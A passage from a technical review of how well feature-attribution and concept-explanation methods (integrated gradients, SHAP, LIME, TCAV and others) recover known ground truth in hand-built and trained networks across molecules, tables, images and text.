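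Henderson, Clevert and Montanari (2021), in *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity*, trained 80 networks for each setting. CAM's attribution AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99 for benzene alone, but 0.62 to 0.69 for the three groups together. GradCAM, a related method that uses gradients, was near chance on the three-group task. Encouraging sparse output weights during training raised CAM's score on one type of network from 0.621 to 0.653. Since the attribution method stayed the same, at least some of the shortfall was due to the networks.

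### Graph networks with weights set by hand

In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) removed this uncertainty by setting the weights of 14 graph networks by hand. Each network detects one motif, a particular arrangement of atoms and bonds, in real molecules. No network made an error when tested on molecules with its motif and on more than five million without it.

In each layer, an atom receives a message from each neighbour. The message is a product of three checks, on the sender, the receiver and the bond between them, so it is zero unless all three succeed. The atom adds up its messages, and a negative constant makes sure that it responds only if enough of them arrive. Several layers of this can recognise a long chain of atoms. In the last step, the network has to decide whether any atom has all the required properties. If $h_{ij}$ is the activity of property $j$ at atom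 $i$, the two versions of this step are

$$r_1 = \max_i \prod_j h_{ij}, \qquad r_2 = \max\Bigl(0,\; 1 - \prod_i \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - \prod_j h_{ij}\bigr)\Bigr).$$

The inner product is an AND over the properties of one atom, and the outer operation is an OR over atoms. For two atoms with inner products $p$ and $q$ between 0 and 1, $r_2$ is $1 - (1-p)(1-q)$, or $p + q - pq$, the usual formula for OR. On real molecules the two versions always give the same decision.

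The oracle marks every atom that belongs to a copy of the motif. The table gives each method's mean AUROC over the 14 motifs and the number of motifs for which it ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule tested.

| Method | Mean, $r_1$ | Mean, $r_2$ | Perfect motifs, $r_1$ | Perfect motifs, $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 | 1 | 11 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 | 2 | 2 |
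| Gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 | 1 | 0 |
| SubgraphX (searches for one group of atoms) | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0 | 0 |
| GNNExplainer (searches for a small sufficient part) | 0.534 | 0.536 | 0 | 1 |
| PGExplainer (trains a second network to score bonds) | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0 | 0 |

The plain gradient was near-perfect when OR was computed with $r_1$ and useless when it was computed with $r_2$. Under $r_2$, the output is already at its ceiling when the motif is present, so every slope is zero. Under $r_1$, the slope is nonzero, but the maximum passes it to only one atom, so if a molecule contains the motif twice, the second copy gets no credit. Integrated gradients also misses the second copy under $r_1$, but it does much better under $r_2$ because it adds up slopes from before the output reaches its ceiling.

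Shapley sampling scored high on average but was seldom perfect on large motifs. On the largest motif, it ranked the atoms perfectly in 3 of 22 molecules, while integrated gradients did so in all 22. When a rule needs many features together, each random order gives all the credit to the feature added last, so with 100 orders some atoms may receive none by chance. Using more orders improved the results. Shapley sampling's perfect scores on two motifs are also weaker evidence than those of integrated gradients, because the team tested it on at most 100 molecules per motif instead of up to 10,000.

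PGExplainer scores a bond from the final-layer activity of the two atoms it joins. In these networks, most atoms have no activity in the final layer, including many in the motif, so PGExplainer can't distinguish relevant bonds from irrelevant ones. A trained network might keep more information in its final layer, so the near-chance score may be specific to this design.

### Where integrated gradients goes wrong

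For one motif, integrated gradients ranked some atom wrongly in about 15% of molecules. Matuszek and colleagues traced a typical case to a nitrogen atom joined to four carbons, of which only three belong to the motif. One unit in the network checks for four carbon neighbours. When integrated gradients has scaled the whole input to a fraction $\alpha$ of its full size, each message is a product of three scaled numbers, and the unit's activity is

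$$\max(0,\; 4\alpha^3 - 3).$$

This is zero until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.91 and then rises. Beyond that point, slightly increasing any of the four carbons raises the output, so the fourth carbon also receives credit.

Matuszek and colleagues count crediting the fourth carbon as an error, since removing it leaves the prediction unchanged. But their network has one branch for a nitrogen with three carbon neighbours and another for a nitrogen with four, so the fourth carbon determines which branch produces the prediction. An oracle based on the computation might well give that carbon some credit. Even full knowledge of the weights doesn't determine whether to use that oracle or one based on the decision, which gives the carbon none.

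The team then used what they had learned to design a network that would make integrated gradients fail. The original detector needs only one layer to find a small motif, a carbon with one hydrogen, a double bond to oxygen and one more neighbour. Integrated gradients explained it perfectly on all 9,999 test molecules. The new version has six layers, four of which only pass signals along. In each of those four layers, an atom keeps its signal only if a neighbour has a second signal, which every bonded atom has.

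This condition always holds in a real molecule, so the decisions stay the same. But on the path from an empty input, the second signal is still growing, and each neighbour appears to contribute. After four rounds, atoms well outside the motif also receive credit. The mean AUROC of 0.97 barely reflects this error, since only 7.6% of the explanations ranked the atoms perfectly.

Matuszek and colleagues also built a more conventional network that detects fluorine together with a carbonyl group. It made no errors on a million molecules, yet integrated gradients scored only 0.708. One reason is that this network represents oxygen by a row of zeros, the same as the baseline, so the oxygen in the carbonyl group never receives any attribution. Another is that fluorine's neighbour must be present but adds nothing of its own to the score.

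In 2018, trained networks scored 0.77 and 0.61 on a very similar rule, and McCloskey and colleagues blamed the networks for the low scores. The two oracles differ, since only the newer one includes fluorine's neighbour, but a network that follows its rule without error can evidently score as low as one that makes errors.

### What training does to a rule

A designer usually gives each step of a rule its own unit, but nothing in training makes a network do the same, so Matuszek and colleagues make no claim about how often the failures they report occur in trained networks. Their motifs also exclude rings, which standard graph networks can't reliably detect, so WOMBAT has no hand-built version of the benzene ring used in the older tasks.

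On the conflict rule in XAI-Units, integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built network and 0.060 on the trained ones, even though the trained ones followed the rule less exactly. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so that fewer slopes vanish at once. An even split between the two features would give an error of 0.044, which is not far from 0.060. Integrated gradients may thus detect a gate more easily when it is spread over many units than when a designer puts it in a single unit.

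## How do the methods score on trained networks whose labels follow a known rule?

A network trained on labelled examples may learn a different rule from the one behind the labels, so a poor score may again be due to the network rather than the attribution method. Researchers have tried to reduce this problem by discarding wrong predictions, testing every possible input, or leaving the network only one thing to learn.

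### Tables with three kinds of rule

For a benchmark published in May 2026, Katakam generated tables with 5,000 rows and 20 columns. Each row has three class scores, and its label is the class with the highest score after some random noise is added. In the linear task, the scores are weighted sums of the first five columns. The other two tasks use these formulas:

| Class | Sparse task | Interaction task |
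|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\sin x_1 + x_2^2$ | $x_1x_2 + x_3$ |
| 2 | $x_3x_4 + x_5$ | $x_4x_5 + x_6$ |
| 3 | $\cos(x_1 + x_2) + x_4^2$ | $x_1x_4 + x_2x_5$ |

All the other columns are noise. Katakam trained a network with four hidden layers on each task and repeated the experiment four times with new data. The oracle comes from the formulas, not the network. In the linear task, a column's importance is its weight times the distance of its value from the average. In the other two tasks, it is the slope of the true formula times the column's value.

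The table gives the average rank correlation with the oracle (Spearman's rho) and the top-$k$ overlap, where $k$ is the number of useful columns. The last row shows what a random ranking would score.

| Method | Linear: rho, top 5 | Sparse: rho, top 5 | Interaction: rho, top 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707, 0.895 | 0.516, 0.514 | 0.534, 0.521 |
| LIME | 0.696, 0.915 | 0.358, 0.423 | 0.230, 0.367 |
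| SHAP | 0.642, 0.801 | 0.511, 0.515 | 0.466, 0.478 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559, 0.685 | 0.403, 0.441 | 0.432, 0.463 |
| Gradient times input | 0.521, 0.643 | 0.400, 0.440 | 0.431, 0.467 |
| Random ranking | 0, 0.25 | 0, 0.25 | 0, 0.30 |

AGOP-IxG has the highest rho on both the linear and sparse tasks, but LIME has the best overlap on the linear task, and SHAP leads on overlap by 0.001 on the sparse one. All four leads are at most about as large as the variation between repetitions, so neither task has a clear winner. On the interaction task, AGOP-IxG leads on both measures by a wide margin. LIME is near the top on the linear task but last on the other two, and its overlap on the interaction task is only slightly better than chance.

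Katakam is the sole author of the benchmark and also invented AGOP-IxG. The method starts from gradient times input and adjusts the gradient $g$ with a matrix built from the gradients $g_i$ at all $n$ training rows:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^{\top}, \qquad e_j = (x_j - x'_j)\,(g M_K)_j$$

Here $e_j$ is the attribution of column $j$ before scaling, $x'$ is the average row, and $M_K$ is $M$ without its weakest directions. If the network seldom responds to a column, the entries of $M$ for that column are small, and so is its attribution. This scaling helps when the same columns matter for most rows, as they do here. But a column that is decisive in only a few unusual rows would have its attribution reduced in those rows too.

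Katakam attributes the method's low scores for noise columns to its removal of weak directions. That can't be the main reason on the interaction task, where one run kept 19 of the 20 directions. The advantage there must come mostly from the weighting by $M$.

### Why the scores are so low

The oracle for the two non-linear tasks has the same form as gradient times input, so that method would match the oracle perfectly if it were applied to the true formulas. It reached a rho of only about 0.4 on the trained networks, and the whole shortfall comes from differences between the networks' gradients and those of the formulas.

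One such difference is that the networks fitted their training data perfectly, including the labels that random noise had changed. To fit those labels, a network probably has to use the noise columns to some extent, so a method that credits them may be right.

Another difference is that a classifier needs to learn only how the class scores compare, because adding the same amount to all three scores changes no prediction. A network can therefore include evidence against class 2 in its score for class 1. In that case, $x_4$, $x_5$ and $x_6$ affect the class 1 score, although the oracle gives them zero. Results on the linear task hint that this happened. If the network had learned the three weighted sums themselves, $M$ would normally have three strong directions. In the run that Katakam describes, it had two, as expected if the network had learned only the differences.

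SHAP's score also depends on the convention for dividing credit. For a class 1 row in the interaction task with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = 0.8$, the oracle gives $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ scores of 1, 1 and 0.8, which counts the joint effect of $x_1$ and $x_2$ twice. Shapley values, with the other rows as the baseline, split that effect and give 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. SHAP would therefore rank $x_3$ first even if the network had learned the formula exactly.

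Katakam had no oracle for two real datasets, one about income and one about credit card default, so he used the remove-and-retrain test (ROAR). All five methods scored within 0.01 of one another, with AGOP-IxG last on the income data and third on the credit data. For four of the methods, accuracy on the income data rose slightly, from 81.5% to about 82%, after the top-ranked 5% to 10% of columns were removed and the network was retrained. Katakam suggests that the retrained networks switched to redundant columns. AGOP-IxG was much faster than SHAP, taking a tenth of a second or less to explain 1,000 rows, compared with about 33 seconds.

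### Which inputs AND, OR and XOR need

With a small logical rule, researchers can test a network on every possible input. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) does this with 21 artificial datasets in which AND, OR and XOR gates feed into one final gate. Each gate has between two and four inputs, and most of the datasets also contain inputs that affect nothing. The oracle is the smallest set of inputs that settles a gate's output:

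| Gate | Needed when the output is true | Needed when the output is false |
|---|---|---|
| AND | All inputs | Any one false input |
| OR | Any one true input | All inputs |
| XOR (exactly one true) | All inputs | Any two true inputs, or all inputs if none is true |

This oracle avoids the dispute over how to divide credit among inputs, because it requires only that a method rank the needed inputs above the irrelevant ones. When inputs are redundant, a method may identify just one of them.

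The researchers trained small convolutional networks, which scan the input with local filters, and small transformers, the architecture behind language models. The main results cover only the networks that classified every input correctly, about three quarters of the total. For each of 14 attribution methods, they counted how often a needed input scored below the highest-scoring irrelevant one, giving both classes equal weight.

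Integrated gradients did best, losing a needed input in 26% of cases. DeepLIFT lost one in 32%, KernelSHAP in 45%, and GradCAM, which weights a late layer's activity by its gradients, in 46%. A method designed for transformers did worst, at 53%. All of these rates are better than chance, since a random ranking of two needed and two irrelevant inputs would lose a needed one about 83% of the time. But they make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because the team tried three ways of reading negative scores (as they stand, as zero, or by absolute value) and kept the best one for each method.

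All the methods did worse on datasets with XOR gates. Many also did worse when the label depended on several inputs together than when any one of them was enough, although GradCAM showed the opposite pattern. The researchers suspect that XOR is rare in photographs and text, where an object is usually a combination of parts that can appear in many places, so attribution methods may work better there. This is plausible, but they can't test it with their data.

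Even in a network with perfect accuracy, the irrelevant inputs can shift the score slightly without ever changing the class. A method that explains the score will then attribute some importance to them. KernelSHAP may also have scored lower because it used too few samples, since its code came from the same library as in the tests on hand-built networks, where this was probably a problem.

The study also exposes a flaw in tests such as ROAR that retrain the network. For each method, the team masked every input that scored no higher than the highest-scoring irrelevant input, then trained a new network on what was left. The new networks outperformed what the remaining inputs should have allowed by 22 percentage points for integrated gradients and by up to 54 for a variant of GradCAM. Even after allowing for educated guesses, the surplus was between 4 and 21 points. The pattern of masks must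 have carried information about the class. Suppose a method keeps both inputs of an AND gate when the output is true but only one when it is false. A new network can then work out the output by counting the masked inputs. ROAR can therefore raise or lower an attribution method's score because of information that was not in the features it kept.

### Shapes over noisy backgrounds

For images, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, used two shapes from the game Tetris, a T and an L, each made of four squares. They placed the shapes on backgrounds of 64 by 64 pixels and trained networks on four tasks:

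- In the linear task, the image contains either a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background.
- In the multiplicative task, the positions are the same, but the shape scales the background instead of adding to it. A shape pixel is then no brighter or darker on average, and a linear model can't find it.
- In the moving-shape task, the T or L can appear anywhere and at any quarter turn. "A T somewhere" is an OR over positions, and at each position it is an AND over pixels.
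- In the XOR task, both shapes are always present, each either added to or subtracted from the background. The class depends on whether the two signs match.

The backgrounds were random noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a network can use a pixel beside the shape to estimate the noise under the shape and cancel it. Such a pixel, called a suppressor, is unrelated to the label. The oracle marks only shape pixels. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, it marks both possible shape positions in every image, because an empty corner is as informative as a filled one.

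Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on three kinds of network, using only images that all the suitable networks classified correctly. They measured the share of attribution that fell on the shapes, and how far the attribution would have to move to match them. For comparison, they ran four procedures that don't use the network, including two filters that highlight edges.

No attribution method was best overall. Most did worse on smoothed noise than on plain noise, as one would expect if they credit suppressors. With smoothed noise, the Laplace filter, a simple edge detector, beat nearly all of the methods on the moving-shape and XOR tasks. Networks with similar accuracy received very different explanations. In the moving-shape task, the explanations of convolutional networks matched the shapes much better than those of a plain network did.

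The edge detector succeeds mainly because of the images. Each shows a sharp shape on a smooth background, so the shape's outline is the only edge, and the filter finds it without any information about the network. The AXE paper points out this weakness in oracles determined by the image. Likewise, attributing importance to a suppressor pixel is wrong as a claim about the label, but it may be correct about a network that uses the pixel to cancel noise.

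The XOR task in XAI-TRIS is also easier than XOR on the values 0 and 1, where Shapley values and integrated gradients give both concepts zero when both are present. In XAI-TRIS the signs $x$ and $y$ are 1 or −1, so the rule can be written as $-xy$. With the zero baseline that Clark and colleagues used, both methods give each shape $-xy/2$, which is never zero. A good score on this task therefore doesn't show that a method can handle XOR on 0 and 1.

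### An attempt to remove the false alarms

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, proposed a correction called PatternLocal. It begins with the weights $w$ of a linear explanation such as LIME's. It then applies those weights to the training data near the input and measures how strongly each feature varies together with the result:

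$$a_j = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_j, \tilde y)}{\operatorname{Var}(\tilde y) + \lambda}, \qquad \tilde y = w^{\top} x$$

The constant $\lambda$ keeps the estimate stable when there are few examples nearby.

The example is an XOR with a suppressor. The label depends on whether two independent signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, have the same sign. The model's inputs are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where $d$ is noise. The model can recover the product of the signals as $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. The slopes of this formula always satisfy $w_1 - w_2 + w_3 = 0$, and the covariance of $x_3$ with $\tilde y$ is the variance of $d$ times this sum. PatternLocal therefore gives $x_3$ an attribution of zero, whereas LIME and the gradient usually give it a nonzero one.

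Zero is right about the label but wrong about the model, because the formula plainly uses $x_3$ and would give different outputs without it.

The calculation also uses covariances from the whole dataset, although the method is meant to use only data near the input. In a very small neighbourhood with a symmetric weighting, the features vary almost independently and by equal amounts. The covariances then become proportional to $w$, and PatternLocal returns the weights it started with. The correction therefore needs a neighbourhood wide enough to capture how the features share noise.

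Gjølbye and colleagues chose the neighbourhood width and other settings by comparing explanations with the true shapes on a separate set of images. Users with real data can't choose settings this way because they have no true shapes to compare with. Several of the competing methods had no settings to tune.

With that help, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on the XOR and moving-shape tasks of XAI-TRIS. For moving shapes on smoothed noise, it beat the other attribution methods but did no better than the edge detectors, and sometimes did worse. The 2025 results therefore confirm the 2023 finding that edge detectors can match or outperform attribution methods.

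The edge detectors had no such advantage on a second dataset, which consists of brain scans with artificial lesions. Each scan contains three to five lesions, all compact or all irregular, and the network has to identify which. In the table, "distance" is how far the attribution lies from the lesions, and "outside" is the share of attribution that misses them. Lower is better for both. The last two columns cover only the parts of the image with scores above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1.

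| Method | Distance, all | Outside, all | Distance, top parts | Outside, top parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

When all scores count, PatternLocal does worse than integrated gradients and even the Laplace filter. When only the top parts count, PatternLocal comes closest to the lesions, but integrated gradients still places more of its attribution on them. That amount varies widely from scan to scan. The Laplace filter's top-scoring parts miss the lesions completely. Gjølbye and colleagues consider the second comparison more realistic because people look mainly at the most highlighted regions. That's reasonable for a doctor glancing at a scan, but the choice of cut-off then partly determines which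 method scores best.

### Birds made of parts

The oracle in XAI-TRIS describes the images. In *FunnyBirds*, a dataset from the same year, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth instead measured importance on the network itself, by removing whole parts of computer-drawn birds. Later researchers reduced these birds to silhouettes for the SAIG framework.

Every bird has one of 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 6 kinds of wings and 9 tails, which makes 2,592 possible combinations. Hesse and colleagues picked 50 of these at random as species and produced 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects.

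Some training birds lack parts. For these, the network learns to give equal probability to every species that has all the parts still visible.

The researchers obtain the oracle by removing one part at a time and recording how far the score of the correct species falls. They then add up the attribution within each part and calculate Spearman's rho between these five sums and the five drops in score. They rescale the average rho so that 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and call the result correctness.

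Correctness was weak in all 24 combinations of network and explanation method. The methods were better at finding the important parts than at ranking them. LIME, for instance, was about as good as integrated gradients at identifying important parts but poor at giving them meaningful attribution sizes. LIME's 2016 recall test did not measure those sizes. Integrated gradients had the best average score among the methods that work on any network. The methods ranked differently on different networks, so a ranking from one architecture may not hold for another.

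Redundancy probably contributes to the weak correctness scores. Five parts define a species, but with only 50 species, a few parts are often enough to identify one. If the species are drawn at random, the tail and wings alone identify about 40% of them, and adding the beak raises that to about 80%. When the tail and wings already identify a bird, removing its beak, eyes or feet doesn't change the training target. An ideal network would then show no drop for any of those three parts, and their order in the oracle would depend on small random effects in training.

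Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing one part at a time assumes the network processes each part separately, which may not be true. They argue that this simplification suits attribution maps because the maps also give each part a single number. The low SAIG scores on silhouettes in 2026 are consistent with their results.

### An image network with an XOR class

Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, set the weights of a convolutional network by hand instead of training it. They argued that this is easier than designing training data without unwanted shortcuts for a network to learn. Their images are grids of small patterns, and one of the five classes is an XOR, meaning that either of two patterns is present but not both.

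They derive the oracle by passing credit backwards through the network. An AND passes full credit to each of its inputs, while an OR divides the credit among its active inputs. In the six-concept example, B and C would get 2 points each, as with single removal, and D and E would get half a point each, as with equal shares. This third convention does not fully match either occlusion or Shapley values.

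XOR was a problem even though the researchers knew every weight. Some of the patterns are themselves defined by an OR, and the researchers found no unambiguous explanation for the absence of such a pattern. They therefore left those patterns out of the test images for the XOR class and for another class defined by absence.

Guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, two variants of the gradient method, both had a precision of 0.70 for pixels that raise the correct class's score, but only 0.44 and 0.47 for pixels that lower it. The lower precision isn't surprising for guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Lee and colleagues' hand-built networks have since made it possible to test a rule with negative contributions, such as gating, on its own.

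### Forcing a network to use an artefact

The most direct way to know which feature a network uses is to make every other feature useless for predicting the label. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) noted that perfect correlation between a feature and the label doesn't guarantee that the network uses that feature. In an earlier dataset of dogs and birds, the background always matched the label, and the dataset's designers expected attributions to highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those images could classify them from the animal alone, the background alone, or both together, so nobody could say in advance which one it would use.

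Their own procedure removes the redundancy:

1. Choose two similar bird species, such as two kinds of tern, with 1,000 training photographs of each.
2. Give every photograph a new label at random, so that nothing in the original picture predicts it.
3. Add an artefact to a limited region of the photographs that now have the positive label. It can be a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, or a change of brightness or hue.
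4. Train a standard image network from scratch and test it on 200 new photographs treated in the same way.
5. Measure what share of the attribution, ignoring signs, falls on the region where the artefact is or would have been.

A network that did not use the artefact would be right half the time and would have almost no chance of reaching 95% accuracy by luck, so an accurate network must use it. The region counts as relevant for both classes because the network may treat the absence of a watermark as evidence for the negative label.

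Zhou and colleagues trained 100 such networks, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, nearly all the attribution should fall inside the region. SHAP came closest, placing an average of 69% of its attribution inside regions that covered 40% of the image. A map of random numbers would have scored 40%. SHAP thus gave a pixel inside the region roughly three times as much attribution as one outside, but almost a third of the total still went to pixels that could not help the network.

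Results varied with the kind of artefact. Several methods identified a watermark's influence more easily when it was present than when it was missing, even though its absence was just as informative. The researchers suggest that the network detects the watermark when it is there and otherwise defaults to "negative". A method like LIME can test the effect of hiding a watermark but not of adding one. In most cases, attribution to the artefact did not rise steadily as the network learned to rely on it. SHAP had more difficulty with fainter watermarks, which an auditor would most need help to find.

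### When the original picture also helps

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept the original label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise. With $r = 0.8$, a network that recognised only the species could be right at most 80% of the time, while one that recognised only the artefact could still reach 100%. The species and the artefact were partly redundant, and the network may have used both.

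To set a standard for this case, the researchers applied Shapley values to accuracy, with the artefact and the rest of the picture as the two players. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, and the artefact gives 1 with or without the rest. If the artefact comes first, it adds 0.5. If it comes second, it adds at least $1 - r$. Its average gain is therefore at least $(1.5 - r)/2$, and dividing by the total gain of 0.5 gives it a share of at least

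$$1.5 - r.$$

For $r = 0.8$, at least 70% of the credit should go to the artefact. With watermarks, SHAP's attribution to the artefact fell as $r$ rose, as it should. With the other artefacts it showed no such trend, although SHAP is meant to estimate Shapley values. This result is weaker evidence against SHAP than the first experiment, because SHAP divides one prediction's score, whereas the standard divides accuracy over many predictions.

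Later benchmarks support the general warning but not the ranking. In XAI-TRIS, versions of SHAP did not consistently lead. In Lee and colleagues' 2025 trigger-word test, removing one word at a time did better than Shapley sampling. Clark and colleagues kept the point about absence by marking the empty corner in their oracle.

### Planted words in beer reviews

Zhou and colleagues used the same idea on text. They gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Only these articles could predict the label, and the network reached more than 97% accuracy.

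The network's attention mechanism gives each word a weight before combining the words into a summary of the review. Many people read these weights as attributions. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received only 8.6% of the attention. Over eleven training runs, their average share of the attention was 10.3%.

One possible defence of attention is that another layer mixes information from neighbouring words into each word's representation before the network applies attention. The network could therefore detect which article a review contains by attending to the noun beside it. The weights would then accurately record one step in the calculation, but they would still mislead anyone who used them to find out which words mattered.

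In a second version, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label. Those in the second half were all the same word, chosen at random. In one run, almost all of the network's attention went to the informative articles. Ten further runs did not reproduce this consistently. The informative articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points, although all the networks were about equally accurate.

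The team also tested rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the review from those words alone. When every article was informative, these models selected almost exactly the right words, apart from one version that tended to pick the first few words of a review. When only half of the articles were informative, the models still selected articles almost exclusively, but they included useless ones. The version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good selections, also missed some useful ones. Although the classification depends only on selected words, a model can select a word and then ignore it.

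*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* has since found a similar weakness on logical rules, where attention lost a needed input in 48% of cases. Attention did better there when its weights were averaged over a whole dataset and used to tell the classes apart. The weights may therefore contain useful information about a model's general behaviour even when they are a poor guide to a single prediction.

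## What happens when the features are concepts inside the network?

The methods so far scored table columns, atoms, pixels or words. For a photograph, such scores can show that a network relied on someone's nose, but not which property of the nose mattered. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) studied classifiers for 40 facial attributes. They altered photographs to lower the score for "pointy nose", then ran the other classifiers on the new pictures and found that the score for "big nose" rose. The two scores moved in opposite directions, although both attributes occupy the same pixels. If another classifier used both attributes, each nose pixel would still get only one score, in which the two effects could cancel.

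A single word can convey several concepts. "Waitress" indicates both a job and a gender, and a score for the word can't be divided between them. To score the job and the gender separately, a method has to find each concept inside the network.

### Concept directions and autoencoder units

Each layer of a network turns the input into a list of numbers, its activations. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which looks for a concept as a direction among those numbers. For "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The direction $v$ at right angles to the dividing boundary points towards "more striped". The slope of the class score along that direction is

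$$S(x) = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v,$$

where $a(x)$ is the layer's activations and $h$ is the rest of the network. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which this slope is positive. Analysts compare it with the scores of random directions to rule out chance.

Suppose a layer has a separate unit for each concept in the six-concept example. Over the 26 inputs that get a "yes", the slope for A is always positive, so A scores 1. The slope for B is positive only when C is present, and the slope for D is positive only when E is absent. B and C therefore score 0.54, D and E score 0.38, and F scores 0. TCAV detects both members of the OR because it uses many inputs, and some contain only one of them. But it doesn't measure the size of the slope, so a concept with a weight of 0.03 would also score 1.

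*Explaining Explainability* (2024) found that concept directions in real networks can be inconsistent between layers, entangled with other concepts, and dependent on where in the image the concept appears.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large stock:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

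Here $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of unit $i$, and $a_i$ is the unit's activity, which is zero for most units on any one input. Researchers usually read the texts that activate a unit most and then name the unit, but the name can mislead. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which tested autoencoders on a toy model with known features, points out that a unit can have exactly the right direction for a feature and still never become active when that feature is present.

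### Hide and Seek

Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, compared concept methods with an oracle based on masking. To compute the oracle, they blacked out the region that shows a concept and recorded how far the probability of the class fell, averaged over 100 images containing the concept. They trained three kinds of image network on two datasets. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the networks predicted "attractive" and "male", and 26 other attributes, such as eyeglasses, served as concepts. COCO-Stuff, a set of everyday scenes, had 20 classes and 103 concepts.

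The paper's own method, also called Hide and Seek, does something similar without labels. SigLIP, a model trained to match images with text, finds the 50 images that best fit a phrase such as "a person smiling", and the patches in them that fit it best. The method hides those patches and averages the fall in probability. It then divides that average by the standard deviation, which lowers the score of concepts with inconsistent effects.

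The team compared it with TCAV and with post-hoc concept bottleneck models (PCBMs). A PCBM is a simple model trained to reproduce the network's predictions from concept scores, and its weights serve as the attributions. The table gives Spearman's rho with the oracle, with the model that supplies the concept scores named in brackets.

| Method | CelebA: ResNet-18, ViT, ConvNeXt | COCO-Stuff: ResNet-18, ViT, ConvNeXt |
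|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.62, 0.51, 0.42 | 0.32, 0.34, 0.26 |
| TCAV | 0.32, 0.21, 0.19 | 0.03, 0.09, 0.12 |
| PCBM (SigLIP) | 0.21, 0.20, 0.29 | 0.16, 0.21, 0.21 |
| PCBM (CLIP) | 0.15, 0.14, 0.20 | 0.17, 0.20, 0.21 |
| PCBM (ResNet-18) | 0.18, 0.16, 0.26 | 0.06, 0.02, 0.06 |

Hide and Seek scores best in every column, but Tokas and colleagues note that their oracle resembles their method and might inflate its scores. The comparison is partly circular because both hide a region and record the fall in probability, whereas TCAV measures how the output responds to a small increase in the concept. The team also chose some of the method's settings by comparing results with the same oracle. The choice of SigLIP mattered most. With CLIP, another model that matches images with text, the correlation for ResNet-18 on CelebA was at most 0.41.

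The correlations on COCO-Stuff are surprisingly low, given how similar the two measurements are. The choice of images, and the way each procedure finds and fills the region, must affect the result a good deal. The oracle may also partly explain the low correlations, since CelebA came with outlines of facial regions, whereas software had to find the concepts in COCO-Stuff.

To answer the charge of circularity, Tokas and colleagues ran a check that doesn't use the oracle. They trained 11 networks, adding a coloured block, with one colour per class, to a different share of the training images for each network, from 0% to 100%. The more a network relies on the block, the less it should rely on real concepts, so the average size of the concept attributions should fall. Hide and Seek's attributions did fall, with a correlation of 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff. TCAV's correlations were 0.27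 and −0.42, neither significant, and no version of PCBM had the right sign on both datasets.

That is useful evidence that Hide and Seek responds to the network and not just to the images. The check doesn't test the ranking of concepts, though, because it uses only one average over all concepts for each network, so a method could pass even if it confused eyeglasses with hats.

Masking doesn't solve the nose problem either, because hiding the CelebA concept "pointy nose" means hiding the nose. The mask for "big nose" would be the same, and only the choice of photographs would differ. Tokas and colleagues also acknowledge that masking can't score concepts without a location, such as lighting or happiness.

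### Redundancy in a crop-mapping network

The same paper contains an example of redundancy in a network trained for practical use. PRUE, a network that marks crop fields on satellite images, receives two pictures of each place, one from the planting season and one from the harvest. Tokas and colleagues hid each type of land in the first picture, in the second, or in both. Hiding inland water in just one picture changed the output. Hiding "complex cultivation", a patchwork of small plots, in either picture alone had almost no effect, but hiding it in both changed the output a lot.

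Tokas and colleagues conclude that PRUE has learned that such land looks different in the two seasons. A simpler description is that PRUE combines the two pictures with an OR, so either one is enough for this concept. Masking one picture at a time would therefore miss the concept, just as removing only D or only E does.

### SHAP on autoencoder units

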